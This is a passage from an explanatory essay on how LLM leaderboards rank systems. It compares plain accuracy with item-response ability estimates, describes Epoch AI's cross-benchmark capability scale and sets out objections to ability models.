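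On a single benchmark, accuracy and estimated ability mostly agree. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* examined more than 3,000 systems on five benchmarks from the first version of the leaderboard. The correlation between accuracy and estimated ability was 0.99 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Still, 23% of systems on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, which the paper attributes to differences in which items the systems solved. Among thousands of systems, a gap of ten places can reflect a very small difference in ability.

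The paper also tested whether the new rankings are more consistent. It split each benchmark's items into random halves and ranked the systems on both. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability. On HellaSwag, which has more items, the difference was smaller, at 0.994 for accuracy and 0.996 for ability. Uneven discrimination matters most when there are few items, because a total over thousands of items is already precise.

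Rankings also transferred better between related tests. The correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions rose from 0.50 to 0.74, and the correlation between college and high-school chemistry rose from 0.44 to 0.90. This is the best evidence that item weights recover something the plain average misses, though the large jump for chemistry needs to be confirmed on other data.

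Agreement is weaker across the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared the overall ranking with a ranking by general ability and found a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Kendall's correlation was 0.66, which means the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order. About 90% of the systems in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 systems in the top 1% did.

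Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top places are sensitive to noise. That is probably true, but their ability estimates also depend on each system's size, tuning and contributor. Such estimates tend to move towards what is typical for a system's group, so a small system with unusually good answers may rank lower because it is small. The general ability also leaves out skills specific to one benchmark, and those skills may have put some systems at the top.

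### Epoch AI's combined scale

Systems on the leaderboard all took the same six benchmarks. Elsewhere, developers choose which benchmarks to report, and a plain average would compare systems on different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by applying the two-parameter idea to whole benchmarks. If system $m$ has capability $C_m$ and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$, its predicted score is

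$$\hat{s}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

The researchers, mostly from Epoch AI, fitted this by least squares to 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but that is enough if different systems were scored on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Since only differences between $C_m$ and $D_b$ matter, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its steepness to 1.

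The scale handles easy benchmarks better than an average does. Near the solution, a benchmark's weight in estimating a system's capability is proportional to $\left(\alpha_b\,s(1-s)\right)^2$, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's steepness and $s$ is the system's score. If two benchmarks are equally steep, one on which the system scores 95% counts about 1/28 as much as one on which it scores 50%.

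The method takes benchmark averages as its input, however, and ignores how many items lie behind them. This is why, as the paper admits, splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. Suppose two equally influential benchmarks imply capabilities of 2.0 and 1.0 for a system. The fitted value is about 1.5. Splitting the first benchmark in two changes it to

$$\frac{2.0+2.0+1.0}{3} \approx 1.67,$$

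though the system has answered nothing new. Archives of item scores such as OpenEval could help researchers correct this.

The paper also says that no single number can describe a system's capabilities. Its prediction errors show a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

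The scale still passes the test that Sijtsma and colleagues consider decisive, because it predicts something outside the benchmarks, namely systems' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

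Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives an interval for each score. Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.2 (interval 150.8 to 160.4) and GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 (interval 149.0 to 159.7). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the half-point gap is no reason to prefer Qwen3.7-Max.

### Objections to ability models

An ability model replaces the average's assumptions with its own, which researchers often don't test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calculated fit statistics for two earlier projects, TinyBenchmarks and MetaBench, which had published item response models without them. The TinyBenchmarks models, which estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 systems, fit very badly on all five benchmarks. The MetaBench models fit well on two benchmarks and poorly on one.

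Good fit can also result partly from how the items were selected. The same paper removed items whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score. This is standard practice in educational testing and removes faulty items, but it also removes items on which generally weaker systems do well, and those items would be evidence against a single ability.

Ability estimates depend on which other systems are in the data. An item's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular set of systems answered it, so adding new systems can change an old system's estimated ability even though its share of right answers stays the same. Many of the leaderboard's systems are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so a mistake that hundreds of copies inherit from one base model will look like a property of the item.

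When *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* estimated item properties from systems released before May 2024 and applied them to later ones, the average error in the ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the systems were split at random. The item properties were still usable, but less accurate for the newer systems, which are usually the ones people want to rank.

The last objection is that ability scores are hard to follow. Anyone with a list of right and wrong answers can check an average, but checking an ability score requires every system's answers and the same software and settings. Qu and colleagues found that a widely used program for item response models failed to produce results on four of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Their own method ran on all six and was at least 41 times as fast as the fastest alternative, which removes the computing problem. A developer whose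 system drops 400 places would still struggle to work out which answers were responsible.
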